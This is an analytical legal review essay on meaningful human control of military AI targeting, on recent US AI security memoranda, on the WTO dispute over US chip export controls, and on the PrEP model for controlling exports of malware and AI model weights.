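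DiNapoli goes a little too far in concluding that such systems have no public rules. The law of armed conflict still binds the commander who approves the strike, and the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, which he cites, require relevant personnel to understand any AI the department uses. But those principles are general, while Directive 3000.09 sets detailed requirements for testing, training and interfaces. It is odd that the directive applies these requirements to a gun that picks its own target but not to software that picks targets for a hundred guns.

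### Rival definitions of meaningful human control

To fill the gap, he proposes requiring meaningful human control of AI throughout targeting, and he compares four earlier definitions of the term. Two come from campaign groups, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and Article 36. The other two come from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

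| Definition | What people must know | Power to intervene | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms control committee | The target area, including any changes since planning | Required | Active thought and time to deliberate |
| Center for a New American Security | Enough about the target, weapon and context to act lawfully | Not required | Conscious decisions, a tested weapon and trained operators |
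| Article 36 | The intended result, the technology and the context | Required | Predictable, transparent technology and accountability |
| ICRC | The weapon, its surroundings and how they interact | Required | Predictability, with limits on targets, place and time |
| DiNapoli | Enough to understand the system's outcomes | Not required | Ability to shape those outcomes |

He defines control as generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" what the system does. People can exercise control as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors, and less control in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father in a park who lets his own four-year-old walk ahead because he has taught her to stop at the road, but stays close to a neighbour's child, whom he has not taught. Testing a system is like teaching the child, so a well-tested system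 needs less supervision.

He leaves the power to intervene out of the standard because he thinks including it makes the standard too narrow and contradicts what states do. At least 30 countries use defensive systems with some autonomy, and some of these systems act too fast for anyone to stop a particular shot. The United States has also rejected meaningful human control, and he thinks it did so partly because it assumed the phrase required intervention.

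The argument from practice is too weak to support his conclusion. Most of these systems shoot at missiles and shells, so their use is weak evidence about software that selects people. A source he quotes about them also notes that controllers who are too late to prevent a wrong engagement can still shut the system down afterwards. He could have kept a duty to give controllers that power without outlawing the systems he has in mind. His own example of a supervisor correcting a swarm of drones depends on that power.

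### Whether his definition rules anything out

In a footnote, he describes a case that fails his test. An analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets and words the request carefully, but she only seems to be in control, because the developers do not understand how the platform produces its list. Either its design is opaque or they have tested it too little. In another footnote, however, he accepts that testing can supply the understanding even when nobody can trace the system's inner workings. He compares this to Kepler, who understood how the planets move decades before Newton explained why. An opaque system can therefore pass, but he does not say how much testing it needs.

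He first uses the C-RAM gun to show that a person who presses a button may contribute very little. Later he counts the same gun, in its fully automatic mode, as under meaningful human control, because the engineers who programmed it built their judgement into it. The two passages are consistent, and the result is reasonable for a gun that shoots at incoming shells. But his definition doesn't limit that reasoning to such guns. If enough testing can make up for an absent operator, it can also make up for an analyst who approves a hundred recommended targets in a shift without reading them, which is the kind of rubber-stamping he set out to criticise.

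The definition excludes systems that nobody understands or has properly tested. But it sets no minimum for what a person must do during an attack, the point on which states disagree most. The ICRC doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control when the weapon selects its target. DiNapoli reports this doubt and replies mainly with the analogy of the two children.

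He answers other critics more fully. Some writers argue that control is an illusion because no person can check data as fast as a machine processes it. He replies that a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument. The reply is fair for a system whose errors are as easy to notice as a wrong note, but an analyst may never learn that a system recommended the wrong house. Other critics fear that restraint would give rivals an advantage. He says that the same argument would defeat every rule of war, including the ban on chemical weapons.

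He considers the standard's vagueness a strength, and compares the standard to the "reasonable person" in accident law and the duty to take "all feasible precautions" in war. But courts defined the "reasonable person" over a great many cases, and they rarely examine target lists, so the Pentagon would mostly interpret its own standard.

He also responds to the objection that good enough software might apply the law better than soldiers do, as Toscano hoped. He largely accepts this but says people are still needed to recognise the humanity of those on the other side. In his example, an autonomous Reaper drone follows enemy fighters through a city. It waits until the street is less crowded, judges the expected civilian deaths proportionate, and fires. One block later there would have been no civilians. He considers the strike lawful but thinks a person might have waited. The law may be stricter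 than he allows, because if waiting carried no disadvantage, the duty of precaution arguably required it. The example also fits badly with his definition. If designers had tested the drone thoroughly and understood it well, it would count as being under meaningful human control when it fired, even though the civilians needed someone able to stop it.

To illustrate accountability, he imagines a drone ordered to attack a man in a blue hat. If the order was wrong or too broad, the commander and the intelligence staff bear most of the blame. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with the designers and testers. This usefully corrects accounts that blame only the operator, though he concedes that finding the responsible person may be hard without good records.

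He also makes a diplomatic case for adopting the phrase. Washington's preferred test is whether weapons carry out their commanders' intentions, and he suggests that a state could ensure this only through control. If Washington adopted the phrase, it could also help decide what it means. Britain already uses it, according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional website, and the British version, which relies on "context-appropriate human involvement", is about as flexible as his. For autonomous weapons, adoption would change the vocabulary more than the practice, as he more or less admits when he says the Pentagon already follows the standard in effect. Applying the standard to target-recommendation software would be a bigger change.

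### American policy since 2024

DiNapoli relies in places on a national security memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024, known as NSM-25, and on a White House framework from the same year. The framework banned uses of AI that would remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This ban was one of the most important rules on the subject, and it relied partly on the phrase DiNapoli wants to abolish.

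President Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds it "and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The new memorandum's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but the ban may survive in some form because the memorandum provides for a classified annex and other rules may still apply.

The memorandum tells agencies to adopt advanced commercial models quickly and from several suppliers, and to make sure that no company can disable or alter a system the military depends on. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as shifting priority from governance to speed. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a page by the privacy group EPIC, says it supports civil liberties only in words. The memorandum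 does keep commanders and agency heads accountable, and it orders common methods for testing AI.

The memorandum also requires AI to be "steerable" and "controllable". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which is close to half of DiNapoli's test. The memorandum has no general requirement for the other half, that people understand the system. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". So on paper, a memorandum meant to speed up adoption requires something like the power to intervene, which DiNapoli left out, although correcting a system after a bad strike might satisfy the requirement.

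The White House also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new text was publicly known by early December. The order refers to "AI systems" and not only to weapons, so the Pentagon could use the update to bring target-recommendation software under the directive. A separate policy on AI in national security systems might also cover such software. The Committee on National Security Systems and the director of the White House budget office were to issue that policy by the same 3 September deadline.

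## Export controls on chips and dual-use technology

The commercial AI models that the White House wants the armed forces to adopt take thousands of specialised chips to train, and more to run. Chips are also the easiest part of AI for a government to withhold from a rival, because they are physical objects, unlike research papers and software, and very few companies can make advanced ones, usually with some American software or machinery. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the purpose as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, whether military or civilian.

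JNSLP has published one article on the dispute over export controls on chips and dual-use technology. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) examines whether the controls violate world trade law. None of the eight AI pieces counted earlier is about trade. The journal's next most closely related article, from 2015, covers export controls on malicious software.

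### How the American rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The list includes advanced AI chips (code 3A090) and computers that contain them (4A090). Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Selling even a fairly ordinary product can require a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies, research institutions and other bodies that the US government regards as a security concern. China complains that BIS normally refuses these licences.

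The rules also apply outside the United States. Anyone who resells a listed American chip from one foreign country to another may need a licence. A factory in Taiwan that makes chips with American technology may also need one, under what are called "foreign direct product" rules. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the older agreements among exporting countries are too slow and rigid for controls like these, so the United States depends either on its allies' own laws or on American rules that bind companies in allied countries.

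A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may still be able to rent one in another country's data centre. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the sender knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China (including Macau) or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of these countries. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The stated reason is the risk of diversion, and qualifying American-headquartered buyers are exempt. BIS (2026), the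 agency that issued the rule, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

### China's complaint

China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2022 by requesting consultations, the first stage of a dispute, and has since expanded the complaint three times. It alleges that Washington restricts civilian goods to keep its technological lead, and that the American control list covers 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international agreements. The main claims concern the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty on trade in goods.

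Under Article I of the GATT, a country that gives an advantage to goods going to one WTO member, including simpler export paperwork, must give the same advantage to similar goods going to every other member. A chip bound for Shanghai needs a licence that the same chip bound for Tokyo does not, so the text appears to favour China. Jaffe repeatedly writes that the article outlaws "most favoured nation" treatment, but the clause he quotes requires it.

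Jaffe still doubts this claim, because no WTO panel seems to have applied Article I to security controls. When Czechoslovakia objected to American export licences in 1949, the member states rejected its complaint by 17 votes to 1 without examining Article I, because they thought the security exception settled the matter. South Korea withdrew a similar complaint against Japan in 2023 before any ruling. Jaffe adds that the United States, the European Union and Japan did not invoke Article I when they challenged China's limits on rare earth exports, and infers that states do not think it suits such cases. That inference is weak, because China's limits applied to exports to every country and so did not discriminate between countries.

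Article XI allows countries to tax exports but forbids them to ban or limit exports by other means, explicitly including export licences. Jaffe finds the case law contradictory. The United States could argue that "licences" means only those used to allocate a quota. The rare earths case offers some support, because the complainants did not use Article XI against the conditions that China set for exporters outside its quotas. But complainants leave out arguments for many reasons, and the rulings mostly favour China. In 1988 a panel held that Japan had restricted semiconductor exports by taking up to three months to issue licences, and a policy of normally refusing licences is harsher than that delay. In 1999 another held that an import licence that officials have discretion to refuse is a restriction.

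A later ruling on Chinese raw materials allows a licence that only carries out a measure justified by another GATT provision. China's claim under Article XI therefore looks stronger than Jaffe suggests, but the outcome would still depend on the security exception.

### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT lets a member take action that "it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", even if the action breaks the agreement's other rules. The action must also fall into one of a few categories. A military-supply clause covers trade in arms and trade in other goods carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". An emergency clause covers action in time of war or another "emergency in international relations".

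The United States told China that national security is a political matter that the WTO cannot review. On this view, a panel can only note that a country has invoked the security exception. No panel has accepted this argument. Panels largely let governments decide what their security requires, but they check for themselves whether an emergency existed and whether the action was plausibly connected to the security interest.

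| Year | Measure | Emergency? | Did the defence succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 | Saudi obstacles to Qatari companies enforcing their rights in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes |
| 2020 | Saudi failure to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated Qatari television | Yes | No, because it had no plausible link to security |
| 2022 | American duties on steel and aluminium | No | No |
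| 2022 | American rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China" | No | No |

The 2022 rulings make the emergency clause a poor defence for the chip controls. The Hong Kong panel required a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations, but the United States and China were still striking trade deals in late 2025. Jaffe therefore recommends the military-supply clause, which does not require a crisis and which no panel has had to interpret in a contested case. He draws on the scholar Kentaro Ikeda, who would ask how likely the goods are to reach armed forces, how sensitive they are, and whether the country invoking the clause faces military tension. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the American ban, which supports the American case that the chips are likely to reach armed forces.

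Jaffe concludes that China's case is "a close call" and that the American defence is somewhere between a close call and likely to succeed. *The Validity of Trade Restrictions on Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2024), a comment in the *American University International Law Review*, takes a firmer position, arguing that the exception covers the controls.

The military-supply clause may not cover as much as Jaffe hopes. It refers to the purpose of the trade, and some military purchases do not show that a chip sold to a Chinese online retailer is meant for the army. If possible military use were enough, the clause would cover steel, lorries and most of what a modern economy makes, which is roughly what Czechoslovakia warned about in 1949. Washington could answer that the same chip serves a retailer and an army equally well, and that no exporter can tell which buyers will pass it on, so only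 a broad control will work. A panel would have to choose between these readings, so the exception does leave it something to decide. It would have much less say over whether the controls are effective or whether milder ones would be enough.

China could also question American good faith, since a government that trades away a security measure may not have considered it essential. In September 2025 the United States extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then agreed to suspend the extension for a year in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. Jaffe reports this bargain but does not connect it with the good-faith test. The argument would probably fail, because panels require only plausibility, and access to minerals with military uses is also a security interest.

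### What a ruling could achieve

Jaffe does not mention that the WTO has no functioning court of appeal, because all seven seats on its Appellate Body are empty. On 24 November 2026, the United States refused for the 102nd time a proposal, supported by 132 members, to start filling them, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States says the body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to.

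A panel's report becomes binding only when WTO members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The losing side can therefore block the report by appealing, because the appeals bench has no members to hear the case. The Hong Kong labelling dispute was still "in limbo" for this reason when Trade Law Daily (2024) reported on it. Some members have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

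If China won, then, the United States could block the ruling, and China could not get WTO permission to retaliate. China has already retaliated without permission, banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024 in response to new chip controls, though it later eased some of its restrictions. A ruling would still have some influence on allied governments, such as those of Japan and the Netherlands, whose own chip controls raise the same legal questions. But Jaffe's fear that a decision could drive the United States or China away from the WTO seems exaggerated, because the losing side can block it.

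China had not requested a panel when the article appeared in April 2026. In June its commerce ministry again accused Washington of abusing export controls, but Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) mentions no new step at the WTO. The WTO's account of the November meeting records only one panel request, from Brazil. Since a respondent can block only the first request for a panel, China could have had one long ago. It may prefer not to, because a narrow reading of the exception would threaten its own mineral controls and a broad one would allow the American chip controls.

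### Cyber weapons and the PrEP model

Code is harder to restrict than chips, which have to pass through customs. *Cyber Weapons and Export Control* (Herr and Rosenzweig, 2015) considers this problem using the PrEP model, which divides malicious software into three components. The *propagation method* carries it to the target, for example by email or on a USB stick. The *exploit* uses a flaw in the target's software to let the malicious code in and run it. The *payload* does what the attacker wants. Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, spread over local networks and USB sticks and exploited flaws in Windows. Its payload changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the staff normal readings.

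Herr and Rosenzweig would treat each component of malware differently. They regard propagation methods as infrastructure, which export law does not suit. They would put exploits on the Commerce Department's dual-use list, because security testers use the same ones as attackers. They would put destructive payloads on the State Department's munitions list, because security testers have no need to wreck a client's system. They define a cyber weapon as the complete package with a destructive payload. By this reasoning, spyware would be on neither list, even if a government uses it against dissidents.

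Herr and Rosenzweig treat their model's fit with existing export law as a sign that it is valid. This test is weak, because they also call the law's standards for listing an item imprecise and somewhat circular. The exclusion of spyware is also open to dispute, since the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, already included software that extracts data in its definition of "intrusion software". They argue more convincingly that code crosses borders too easily for licences to stop it, and that strict rules would burden independent researchers more than established companies. They see more leverage over defence contractors, which depend on federal money.

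### From malicious code to AI models

Herr and Rosenzweig do not discuss AI, so applying their framework to it is an extrapolation. An AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are most like an exploit, because the same file can help a company find flaws in its own software or an attacker find them in someone else's. Weights would then go on the dual-use list. Weights trained specifically for destructive attacks would be more like a payload and could go on the munitions list.

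However, PrEP sorts components by their intended effect, which works poorly for general-purpose models because developers do not build them for one effect. A single model could draft the deceptive email, find the flaw and write the destructive code. A buyer could also retrain a harmless model after export, so its classification at the border would be a poor guide to its later use. The paper's reasons for doubting controls on code apply better to these models, since no licence can recall weights that a developer has published.

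The United States has retreated from controlling model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created a listing for certain model weights as part of a worldwide licensing scheme for chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and the November 2026 rule deleted the listing, as Morrison Foerster explains.

China also restricts exports of some AI technology. In 2020 it added the technology behind personalised recommendations to its catalogue of restricted exports, which companies need a licence to send abroad. The catalogue makes it awkward for China to argue at the WTO that export licences for civilian technology are unlawful, although the GATT covers only goods, and an algorithm may not count as one.
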